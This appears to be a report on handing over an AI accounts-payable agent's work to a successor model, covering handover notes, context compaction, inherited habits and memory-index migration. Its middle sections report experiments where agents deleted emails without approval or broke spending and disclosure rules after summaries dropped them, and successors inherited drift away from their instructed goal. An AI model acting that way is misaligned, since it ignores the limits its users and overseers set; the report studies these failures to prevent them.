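The accounts-payable agent could lose knowledge this way. Suppose one supplier overcharges at the end of most quarters. Each transcript shows a single corrected invoice, and the agent's note after each session records only that correction. Anyone who reads only the latest note will miss the pattern, because seeing it requires reading several transcripts together.

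### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

Relay differs from Memory in three respects: a new agent plays each life, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each writer works from an earlier note instead of the evidence. The other two chains let Liu separate these. If M, F, C and R are the scores in Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

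The first bracket is the loss from changing the agent, since the player has the complete record in both conditions. The second is the loss from compressing the full record once, into 300 characters. The third is the loss from compressing repeatedly. Liu ran all four conditions for three models, on the ten worlds where each model's loss was largest. The losses below are in marks.

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Share of the loss recovered by writing from the record |
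|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Liu detected no loss from changing the agent, and new GPT-6 Astra agents did slightly better than the agent that had played every life. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. GPT-5.6 Terra lost about as much from summarising the record once as from summarising summaries, probably because it is worse at summarising a long record, so access to the record helps less when the writer is weak.

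The 70% and 82% may be somewhat too high. Liu chose the ten worlds because they had the largest losses, and in some of them Relay may have scored badly partly by chance. On all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%. On the 29 worlds that Liu ran for GPT-6 Astra, it recovered 0.45 of 0.54 marks, or about 83%.

Longer notes also helped. In its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes of 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, and gained nothing more from 3,000. A longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain but a later writer may. Writing from the record gave a score of 3.47 with only 300 characters.

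Changing the instructions to the writer did little. In the same worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when he asked for a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. With 1,500 characters, it scored 3.49 when asked to mark which rules it had verified and record what it couldn't explain, lower than with the plain request. A team whose notes are too thin should therefore give the writer more of the record before working on a better template.

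The tests used small artificial worlds and models from only two providers, and the code isn't public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the runs. The size of the loss in an accounts department could be quite different. The full record was short, at most eight lives of no more than 60 moves each, and a strong model could read all of it at once. That isn't possible with 14 months of transcripts, so the company has to divide them up.

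### Standing instructions that summaries drop

An agent that has run for months has probably been summarising its own history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary, a process called context compaction. The retiring agent may therefore have lost information long before anyone asks it for handover notes.

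A summary's content can matter more than its length. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Shuyu Liu (2026) gave agents ten linked planning tasks and 24 turns to complete them. With the full history, an agent running a DeepSeek model made about 19 calls to look up information. When the harness deleted the oldest turns to shrink the history to a fifth of its size, the agent made 55, mostly to find facts it had already seen. With a summary as short as that trimmed history that kept the observed facts, it made about 20.

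With GPT-5.5, deleting old turns tripled the number of look-ups, while the share of tasks completed went from 80% to 85%, a difference well within chance. Counting only finished tasks would have missed much of the extra work. Liu found no increase in look-ups in a second environment, ALFWorld, where the agent could observe the relevant facts again directly. Including facts that the successor could look up in the handover notes saves it effort, but facts that exist only in the history, such as the reason a payment failed, are lost if the notes omit them.

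Standing instructions are particularly easy to lose. A summary written to keep a task going will describe the task, but it may leave out an instruction such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" because that isn't part of the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

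In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed instructions of this kind in long histories and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Methods that only cut text kept almost none, and the results for GPT-5.4 mini ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the material and the compaction prompt. For two of the three test sets, they joined separate sessions on similar topics to make the histories long enough, but losses were also heavy in the third, where each history was a single research session. On real coding sessions with instructions that people had written themselves, no method kept more than 29%.

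Emphatic wording, repetition and a position near the end of the history all helped standing instructions survive, but not reliably. Over 90% survived when a small model read only the user's messages, copied out any standing instructions and appended them to the summary as a separate list. The agent may still disobey an instruction that survives. In the inbox test, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

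*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern with seven models. None broke a rule while it was visible, but after one compaction they broke rules in 30% of sessions. In a sample judged by three other models, violations occurred in 40% of cases where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where it had kept it. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rates may be lower in practice.

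Rules specific to an organisation are most at risk. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. A successor will probably refuse to disclose someone's identity number whatever the notes contain, but it cannot know that payments above €10,000 need a second signature unless somebody passes that rule on.

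The model that wrote the summary also mattered more in Chen's tests than the model that read it. Agents running GLM-5.1 broke organisational rules in 7% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and in 53% when DeepSeek did, so a better successor can't be expected to make up for poor notes. Chen removed the problem by reinserting the exact text of the rules after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens (short pieces of text). Rules were also preserved when they were in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses leave out of compaction. The company should put its payment rules there, word for word, and use the handover notes for the state of the work.

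### What hospitals learned from structured handovers

Hospitals have tested structured handovers on a much larger scale. I-PASS is a scheme for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. As *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* explains, the letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points.

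*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared nine hospitals before and after they introduced the program. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if the program caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took no longer than before.

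The study had no separate control group, so something else that changed over the same period could have contributed. The Hospitalist (2015) pointed out that a before-and-after design can't establish the cause. A later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found less benefit for patients. Surgeons' handovers were still more complete after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications showed no significant change.

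Even so, structure seems to have helped doctors more than it helped the agents in the two handover experiments. The most likely explanation is that structure reminds writers to include what they already know. A tired doctor who knows that a patient is deteriorating may forget to mention it, and a fixed list prompts the doctor to do so. In the hidden-rules worlds, the agent writing the notes hadn't worked out the rule, so no heading could prompt it to write the rule down. When agents omitted information that was plainly in the record, such as standing instructions, a separate list helped them a great deal.

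The hospitals' programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep people using it, so the study can't show how much the form's headings contributed by themselves. When the incoming doctor restated the handover, the outgoing doctor could correct misunderstandings, whereas the successors in the agent experiments received a text and couldn't ask its writer anything.

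While both systems are running, a company that is retiring an agent can have the successor read a note and state what it would do next and what it must not do. A clerk then compares the answer with the record. The clerk shouldn't leave the check to the retiring agent, which can only answer from its own notes and whatever else its harness retrieves. An interview with the old model shortly before retirement has the same limitation.

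### A model note for the accounts-payable agent

The company needs one page of standing rules for the whole agent and a short note for each supplier with open or recently finished work. The note below is an invented example about an invoice for 62 boxes of paper at €100 each.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| State of the work | Unresolved. Invoice 4417, €6,200, is unpaid | Accounting system |
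| Finished, leave alone | Invoices 4390 and 4402 are paid | Payment log |
| What happened | The delivery note shows 58 boxes, not 62. On 12 January the agent asked for a €400 credit note. No reply yet | Transcript 8812 |
| Tried without success | On 15 January the agent tried to pay the undisputed €5,800. The bank rejected the payment because the account was closed | Payment log, transcript 8840 |
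| Seen across several transcripts | The supplier also overcharged at the end of three of the last four quarters | Transcripts 2107, 4630, 7015 |
| Uncertain | An email of 16 January gives a new account number. Nobody has confirmed that the supplier sent it | Transcript 8851 |
| Rules that apply | Rule 3: a clerk must confirm new bank details by telephone | Standing rules, approved by the head of accounts payable |
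| Open obligation | Number 14: the agent promised the supplier an answer by 30 January | List of open obligations |
| Next step | A clerk calls the number in the signed contract. Pay nothing before then | Writer's proposal |
| What may need undoing | The agent saved the new account number as a draft. Delete it if the supplier doesn't confirm it | Supplier database |

Software can fill in the first two rows and copy the applicable rule and the obligation from the lists that hold them. A model writes the rest and gives a transcript number for each statement, so that a clerk can check a doubtful line in a minute or two. The numbers probably won't make the successor perform better, since asking writers to mark what they had verified didn't help in Liu's worlds.

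The writer should get all the transcripts that concern the supplier, along with any existing notes. If the company has 300 suppliers, each note will cover an average of 30 transcripts, which a current model can usually read at once. For a supplier with hundreds, the company can divide the transcripts by subject and have the model write a note on each subject from the originals. A clerk who spends five minutes on each note could check 300 notes in 25 hours, a small fraction of the time it would take to read every transcript.

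The successor's model can write the notes if it is the stronger of the two, since a new agent with the full record lost nothing in Liu's experiment. The company would have to give it temporary access to the transcripts in a way that respects the limits on personal data. The company should also finish the notes before deleting the 4,000 routine transcripts, because a pattern such as the quarter-end overcharging may be visible only in them.

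The agent will keep working after the first draft, so each time a supplier's situation changes before the retirement date, the company should have the note rewritten from the full set of transcripts. Giving a model the old version and the latest transcript is easier, but that is the Relay condition, in which the models lost the most.

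## How much of the old system's working history the successor should read

The model that writes the handover notes needs the full transcripts, but the successor may work better without them. A transcript contains facts, such as what the old system promised a supplier, and it also shows how the old system went about its work. Language models tend to imitate the text they have just read, so a successor that reads a long working history can pick up the old system's methods and mistakes.

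Suppose the accounts-payable agent always checked for duplicate invoices by searching the ledger for the supplier's name. A better model would also search for the invoice number and amount. But if its prompt opens with forty transcripts of searches by name, it may search only by name and miss the same duplicates.

### How habits pass from one model to the next

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, measured this effect in tasks that span several sessions, each depending on the earlier ones. In Web Shopping, the agent buys six compatible products, one per session, from a shared budget. In Travel Planning, it adds one traveller per session to a group trip. In Web Search, it answers questions that build up to a harder one.

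Choi and colleagues had one model handle the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. A second model then took over with the complete history in its prompt, including the first model's reasoning. For comparison, the second model also did the whole series alone. They used three pairs of models. Two of them paired Qwen3.5-4B with a much stronger model, either Qwen3.5-27B or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The third pair, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, was more evenly matched.

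To measure habits, they counted features of each session, such as the number of words in a search query, and calculated a normalised shift:

shift = (successor with inherited history − successor with its own history) / (predecessor with its own history − successor with its own history)

A shift of 0 means the successor worked as it normally does, and 1 means it worked like its predecessor. In Web Shopping, the 27B model normally wrote queries of 8.2 words and the 4B model 3.8. After the 27B model inherited the 4B model's history, the shift was 0.85, so its queries shrank to about 4.5 words. It also mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the smaller model did (a shift of 0.99).

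The weaker model changed just as much in the other direction, and its queries grew to about 7.9 words. The 27B model repeated an identical search in 48% of its shopping sessions, compared with 8% for the 4B model, and the 4B model adopted most of this bad habit too (0.76).

### Full history, pruned reasoning or summaries

Choi and colleagues then tried two ways of editing the history at the switch. One removed the predecessor's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. The other replaced each session with a summary written by Qwen3.5-27B but kept the user's original request word for word. The table gives the percentage of the remaining sessions that succeeded, averaged over the three kinds of work.

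| Predecessor → successor | Successor did every session itself | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma → Qwen 27B | 43.3 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 27B → Gemma | 34.9 | 40.2 | 39.7 | 41.1 |

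A stronger successor did best with summaries, and a weaker one with the full history. Removing the reasoning hardly helped the stronger models, probably because they could still see the predecessor's actions. For the 27B model, the shift in query length fell from 0.85 to only 0.70 without the reasoning, but to 0.46 with summaries.

Even with summaries, the stronger successors scored 13 and 6 points lower than when they did all the work themselves. Some of that loss comes from the predecessor's mistakes rather than its habits. If the predecessor has bought the wrong camera, the successor has to find a lens for it, however the history is written. When Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures before the switch, the full history lowered the 27B model's score in Web Shopping by 14.5 points instead of 33.4, and DeepSeek's score in Travel Planning by 0.6 points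 instead of 13.4. Some of these comparisons rest on less than a third of the tasks, but they suggest that correcting the old agent's errors in the ledger could matter as much as deciding what the successor reads.

Which model is stronger depends on the job. Gemma did slightly better than Qwen 27B at shopping and much worse at planning trips. When Qwen 27B took over travel plans from Gemma, its score fell from 51.8 to 29.7 with the full history but was 51.6 with summaries. In shopping, Qwen 27B scored lower with summaries of Gemma's sessions (53.7) than with the full history (60.0).

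A weaker model's habits can also help a stronger one. In a small set of physics problems, DeepSeek scored 52.7 with Qwen 4B's history and 44.9 with its own. On its own, DeepSeek often reasoned until it hit the length limit, and it did this less after reading the smaller model's answers.

### A rule for agents that have run on several models

An agent that has been in service for 14 months may have changed models more than once, so its history can contain work by models both stronger and weaker than the next one. Choi and colleagues propose a rule for this situation called DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History). When a stronger model takes over, the harness summarises the weaker model's sessions and keeps the stronger model's sessions in full. When a weaker model takes over, it receives the history unchanged.

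DASH beat the full history in all 16 combinations tested on series in which two models alternated, by between 0.6 and 18.6 points. The combinations covered four pairs of models and two kinds of work, with either model starting. DASH also beat a simpler rule, which summarised everything whenever a stronger model took over, in 11 of the 16, usually by a little.

A company can follow this rule only if it knows which model wrote each transcript. The invented company should therefore label every transcript with its model's name and version now, while the logs and configuration files still show them.

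Choi and colleagues ran each condition only once, and used only models that expose their reasoning, which excludes current Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The difference in ability between a 4B and a 27B model is also probably larger than that between a retiring commercial model and its replacement, so the losses in practice may be smaller.

### Inherited goals and answers

A successor can also inherit a predecessor's drift away from its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour low emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually shifted to favouring low emissions. The newer models tested held to the profit goal for all 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. When they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already shifted, Qwen3-235B and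 Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured low emissions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the profit goal.

In a variant where the goal was scheduled to change partway through, several successors invested new money correctly but kept the shares they had inherited. An accounts-payable successor could make a similar mistake by applying a new spending limit to new invoices but leaving in place recurring payments that exceed it.

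A simple test of obedience wouldn't have predicted these failures. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its standing instructions when a user message contradicted them, but it still inherited the drift. These models are old, and current ones may resist drift better, but a company should test its successor with real history in the prompt before relying on that.

Shorter conversations show a milder version of the problem. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which nine models each wrote the last answer in conversations that another of the nine had begun. In one test, the questions were about a passage that stayed in the prompt throughout, but some successors kept to their predecessor's earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about 4.5 points out of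 100 after taking over from GPT-5-nano. In a second test, models had to follow a growing list of formatting rules, and switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. The largest gain came when the weak GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Copied mistakes can outlast the transcripts they came from. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent repeating an error from a stored run, after which the harness stores the new run and the agent can copy it in later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction when the old error influences a newly written memory. Once that has happened in the accounts department, deleting the old agent's transcripts won't remove the error, because the successor's own records contain it.

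### A stronger model taking over half-finished code

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied switches between models partway through a single programming task and also measured the cost. They used the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models at seven points, in both directions, and gave the successor the full log, a summary by the predecessor, a summary by the successor, or no log at all. The successor always inherited the files as the predecessor had left them. The study included 58,000 runs, counting those in which one model worked alone.

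The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. Each column covers only the tasks still in progress at the switch, so the results for a model working alone differ between columns.

| What the successor received | Haiku → Opus | Luna → Sol | Opus → Haiku | Sol → Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the predecessor | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
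| Summary by the successor | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| No log, only the edited files | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| For comparison: weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| For comparison: stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

When Opus took over from Haiku with the full log, it solved 69.2% of the tasks at $1.61 per task. Opus alone solved 79.2% at $0.72. Even a user who has already started with Haiku would do better to discard its log and edits and start again with Opus. Haiku had cost about $0.18 per task by the switch, so restarting would cost $0.90 in total, $0.71 less than continuing, and solve 79.2% of the tasks. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from the separate runs.

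The cost was high because Opus had to process Haiku's long log again at every step. Each step after the switch cost 2.2 times as much with the full log as with Haiku's summary. For the GPT models, which have different prices and shorter runs, giving Sol Luna's full log was cheaper than using Sol from the start. However, Sol's solve rate was 16 percentage points lower with Luna's log than when it worked alone.

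Both stronger models did better with no log than with the full one. The gain was 3.1 points for Opus (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 for Sol (9.2 to 15.4). Replacing the full log with a summary helped less, and for Sol that improvement could have been due to chance. Even without the log, Opus scored seven points lower than when it worked alone, probably because Haiku's faulty edits were still in the files.

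Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised the share of problems it solved only from 69.3% to 70.5%, and raised the cost by five cents. Labeling the old transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for leaving them out of the prompt.

The stronger model's summaries weren't better. Opus did about two points better with Haiku's summaries than with its own, and Sol did equally well with both. That weakens the case for always having the stronger model write the notes, although these summaries covered one interrupted task, not months of work.

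### A weaker model taking over

The ranking reversed when the weaker model was the successor. Haiku solved 65.6% with Opus's log and 60.9% without it, and Luna solved 81.0% with Sol's log and 75.4% without it. Without the log, Haiku also needed 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, and Luna needed 2.0 times as many, apparently because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

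This helps explain why the full log did best in KC and Budathoki's experiment. The successors were either the same model as the predecessor or models that solved fewer tasks from the code alone, so none of them would do much worse by imitating the predecessor.

The effect of direction varied by task. Ganz and colleagues also tried chat tasks in which the user gave the requirements one at a time, so only the successor saw them all. With the full history, a stronger Claude successor made up 86% of the difference between the two models. In web research, where the predecessor's searches had probably turned up evidence that was still useful, a stronger GPT successor made up 96%, though at a higher cost than starting again. An invoice dispute awaiting the supplier's reply may be more like these tasks than like half-finished code.

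### A log the successor can search

A middle course between putting the history in the prompt and withholding it is to save the predecessor's actions and their results to a file that the successor can search when it wants. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with placing the whole history in the prompt. The table shows results on the 113 programming tasks of DeepSWE. The small model Qwen3.8-27B started each task, and a stronger model took over after 75% of Qwen's usual number of steps.

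| Successor | Successor alone | History in the prompt | History in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 61.1%, $3.16 | 38.9%, $2.61 | 53.1%, $1.87 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5%, $4.73 | 37.2%, $5.76 | 50.4%, $2.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1%, $5.32 | 58.4%, $8.84 | 67.3%, $5.74 |

Across two sets of tasks and two switching points, stronger successors did better with the file in 10 of 12 comparisons and cost less in 11. In the other direction, Qwen usually did better with the history of GLM or Kimi in its prompt. When it took over from GPT-5.6 Sol, it did better with the file in three of four comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Sol's full reasoning isn't available, so Qwen can learn less from its history. They didn't test a successor with no history, so we can't tell from their results whether a searchable file is better than good notes.

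In tests of when a cheaper model could safely take over from a stronger one, the cheaper model usually succeeded once the stronger model had produced a working draft, tested it and narrowed the remaining work to a specific repair or check. AgentBaton is a small model trained to recognise that point. Across 11 pairs of models and two sets of tasks, switching when AgentBaton signalled cut costs by 65.9% on average. Accuracy stayed within 5% of the stronger model's score in 12 of the 22 combinations and fell by more than that in the other ten.

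A company that moves to a cheaper model can apply the same idea by having the old agent finish its hardest disputes before it retires. The company shouldn't let the old agent choose when to hand over. When Li and colleagues had the stronger models choose, Kimi K3 never handed over, GLM-5.3 did so in 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time but saved much less money than it could have.

### From switches during a task to retirement

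Providers usually recommend a newer model as the replacement, so most retirements resemble the cases where a stronger model takes over from a weaker one. The sensible default is therefore to keep the old transcripts out of the successor's prompt. If the company moves to a weaker model to save money, good examples of the old agent's work become worth including. Because strength varies by task, the company should compare the two models on its own invoices and not rely on general rankings.

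The experiments covered only single tasks or short series of sessions, unlike a retirement after months of service, and the successor usually had most of the history in its prompt. A successor might pick up habits more firmly from fourteen months of transcripts than from a few sessions. Or the longer history might have less effect, since the successor can read only a small part of it at once. In Web Search, the transfer of habits weakened after the harness had compacted the history.

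Most of the retiring agent's 9,000 transcripts concern finished jobs. A successor that receives a new invoice rarely needs to see how the agent handled one last spring. Leaving out old transcripts should therefore do less harm after a retirement than in the middle of a task, when a successor taking over half-written code needs to know what happened an hour ago.

### Keeping the full record without using it as an example

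The transcripts are still worth keeping, because notes based on earlier summaries lose too much. Summaries can also weaken instructions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports that handovers in ordinary prose turned requirements into caveats or optional checks, even when the issue was still visible. Restoring the original requirements improved the next agent's response, but they can be restored only if someone has kept them.

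The company can meet both needs by separating the people and programs that read the record from the agent that does the daily work. Ganz and colleagues did this on a small scale. When they removed a log from the prompt, they saved it to an audit file that the successor never saw. For the accounts-payable agent, the arrangement could work as follows:

- The session that writes a supplier's note ends when the note is finished. The successor starts a new session with only the note, the standing rules and the open obligations.
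- The note states facts, promises and reasons. It leaves out how the old agent usually worked, unless the head of accounts payable has approved a method. An approved method goes into the standing rules as an instruction, such as "search for duplicates by invoice number and amount".
- If the successor needs more detail, a clerk finds the passage in the archive and supplies that passage alone.
- If the successor is the weaker model, the company adds a few transcripts of well-handled cases, after a clerk has checked them and removed personal details.

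The company has to decide separately what to do with the agent's 1,200 stored notes and whether to train a successor on its old transcripts. The value of the notes can depend partly on which model wrote them and which one reads them. Training on the transcripts can pass on traits that nobody intended.

Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a possible successor before an upgrade. The invented company could take 40 closed disputes, including some that the old agent handled badly, and run each one twice from the same starting point. In one run the successor gets only the notes, and in the other it also gets the old transcripts, cut off before the outcome. If the successor repeats more of the old agent's mistakes with the transcripts than without them, the transcripts should stay in the archive.

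## Moving the memory store to a new model

The transcripts can stay in the archive, but the accounts-payable agent uses its 1,200 notes and search index every day, so its successor needs something in their place. A plain copy may not work well, because the old model decided what went into the notes and the index is tied to its embedding model.

### Four formats, and who writes and reads them

Suppose a supplier's contract allows 45 days for payment. An agent can store that fact in several ways.

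| Format | What the store holds | How the successor uses it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The whole email exchange about the contract | Reads all of it each time | The history outgrows the prompt |
| Searchable chunks | The same emails in short pieces, each with an embedding | Reads the few pieces that a search returns | The search misses the right piece |
| Model-written notes | "Supplier 112 wants payment within 45 days" | Reads the notes | The old model left something out |
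| Records under a fixed schema | Supplier 112; payment terms; 45 days | Looks up the field | The schema has no field for the fact |

The writer is the model that turns the history into a store, and the reader is the model that later answers from it. One model usually does both jobs before a retirement, but afterwards the successor reads what its predecessor wrote. The embedder is a separate model that computes the embeddings for searches.

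If the company replaces only the language model, it can keep the existing index, because the model receives the text that a search returns, not the embeddings. If the company replaces the embedder, it has to recompute every embedding.

### A controlled test of inherited memory

Goyal and Ray (2026) compared the four formats under the same change of model in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They wrote 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each, about single facts, facts that had changed, contradictions, chains of relations and things with more than one name. The names and answers were random codes, so a model couldn't have learned them in training or guessed them. Software checked whether the model's answers matched exactly.

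The two models were small and open: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. Each wrote notes and fixed-schema records for every history, and each then answered questions from its own stores and from the other model's. Goyal and Ray measured the result as retained performance:

retained performance = (score with the inherited store − chance) / (score with a store the successor wrote itself − chance)

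Subtracting chance matters when a model can guess. On yes/no questions, where guessing scores 50%, a successor that scores 75% with inherited memory and 90% with its own has retained 25/40 of its performance, or 0.63. Without the subtraction, the figure would be 0.83. In this experiment chance was effectively zero, so retained performance is the score with inherited memory divided by the score with the successor's own memory.

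| Format | Successor (reader) | Score with its own store | Score with the inherited store | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Qwen | 47.19% | 33.91% | 0.72 |
| Notes | Llama | 37.62% | 47.53% | 1.26 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.78% | 98.80% | 1.00 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.56% | 84.45% | 1.00 |

Qwen did much worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama did better with Qwen's, mostly because Qwen wrote better notes. Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes, compared with 34% and 38% with Llama's. In a calibration run, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's longer notes kept 64.5%. Having the successor rewrite the notes in its own style didn't help, which also suggests that the notes were missing facts rather than hard for the successor to read.

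A newer model will usually write better notes than the one it replaces, so most retirements probably resemble Qwen's case. Qwen would have written better notes than the old ones, so its low ratio doesn't mean that it couldn't understand them.

A high ratio can also be misleading. Llama had a ratio of 1.26 but answered fewer than half the questions correctly, compared with 71.2% when it read the full transcripts (Qwen scored 91.1%). A company that measures retained performance should also report the scores.

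### How an average hid the loss

The average of 0.72 and 1.26 is 0.99, which makes the change of model look harmless. Two of the four predictions that Goyal and Ray recorded before the main runs failed because of this kind of averaging. Each prediction required an effect of more than five percentage points, averaged over both directions or both readers.

| Prediction | Estimated effect, in points | Result |
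|---|---|---|
| Notes lose retained performance when the reader changes | −1.47 | Failed |
| Notes lose more than fixed-schema records | −1.51 | Failed |
| A half-migrated index gives less accurate answers than a fully re-embedded one | +6.95 | Held |
| Repairing notes from the full history works better than repairing them from the notes alone | +8.90 | Held |

A company moves its memory store in only one direction, so the average result for both directions is of little use to it. A team moving from Llama to Qwen would have lost 13 points of accuracy, even though the average showed a slight gain.

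Moving a store in the unfavourable direction, from a smaller model to a larger one, doesn't always cause heavy losses. *MIGRO* (2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, also tests Mem0, an older system in which a model extracts facts from conversations. With a Mem0 store built by a 4B Qwen model, three larger Qwen models scored 53.2, 57.1 and 57.2 on questions about long conversations. With stores they had built themselves, they scored 54.9, 54.4 and 57.2. These models all belong to one family, and the small one may have extracted facts well enough for this task.

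The result for fixed-schema records needs the most caution. Goyal and Ray took their schema from the fields of the scripted events, so every fact in the histories had a place in it, but suppliers' emails contain facts nobody planned for. The readers also queried the records differently from the notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The experiment covered only one pair of small models, with histories short enough for either model to read in full. The figures could be quite different for a current commercial model and 14 months of invoices.

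### Where the information goes missing

Goyal and Ray also identified which stage caused the errors. They first gave the reader exactly the stored items relevant to a question, then gave it the original event. Any improvement at the first step means the search had failed to find the items, and any further improvement at the second means the writer had omitted or damaged the fact.

With notes, accuracy averaged 58.4 points below perfect. Supplying the right notes recovered 3.6 of those points, and supplying the original events recovered another 46.7. With searchable chunks, the shortfall was 45.0 points, and supplying the right chunks recovered 36.4. If a successor model gives poor answers, the company should therefore check what the notes contain and what the search returns before blaming the model.

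This experiment used a basic search that returned the eight chunks whose embeddings were closest to the question, without a keyword search or a second ranking. Better searches help considerably. *MIGRO* scored 54.2 with its combined search and 44.8 with embedding similarity alone.

### Why two embedding models can't share an index

An embedding works like a set of coordinates for a text. A search embeds the question and returns the stored texts whose coordinates are closest. This comparison works only if the same model embedded the question and the stored texts.

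In a simplified example, an embedder represents each text as two numbers. The old version places texts about late payment at (1, 0) and texts about bank details at (0, 1), and the new version does the reverse. Each version works correctly on its own. But the new version places a question about late payment at (0, 1), so a search of the old index returns texts about bank details. The software reports no error, because both versions produce two numbers. Versions of a real embedder differ in more complicated ways, but the problem is the same.

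Goyal and Ray measured the damage by replacing version 1.0 of the open embedder bge-large-en with version 1.5. Both versions produce 1,024 numbers for each text. The table gives the average accuracy of the two readers' answers.

| Index | Accuracy | Gain over the old index |
|---|---|---|
| All chunks embedded with the old version | 42.57% | – |
| Half old, half new, in one index | 47.53% | 4.96 points |
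| All chunks embedded with the new version | 54.47% | 11.90 points |
| Ideal routing between separate indexes | 59.60% | 17.03 points |

The half-migrated index gained 4.96 of the available 11.90 points, so it lost about 58% of the upgrade's benefit. A team that checked only for improvement over the old index would have thought the migration a success. The two embedder versions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.904 between their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. Mixing unrelated embedders could do more harm.

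Nobody can build the ideal router, because it requires knowing in advance which index holds the answer. The ideal router probably did better than full re-embedding because it had fewer wrong chunks to choose from.

### Rebuilding, routing or translating

The simplest safe method is to build a second index with the new embedding model while the old index stays in use. The company tests the new index, then switches all searches to it at once. From then on, the software must embed every question with the new embedding model.

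If rebuilding takes too long, the company can run two separate indexes for a while. The software embeds each question with both models and searches each index with the matching embedding. It can take the top few results from each index, but it shouldn't compare their similarity scores directly because the two models may use different scales. If the records are split by something the software knows, such as invoice year, it can search only the relevant index. Two indexes cost about twice as much to run, and the old embedder has to remain available.

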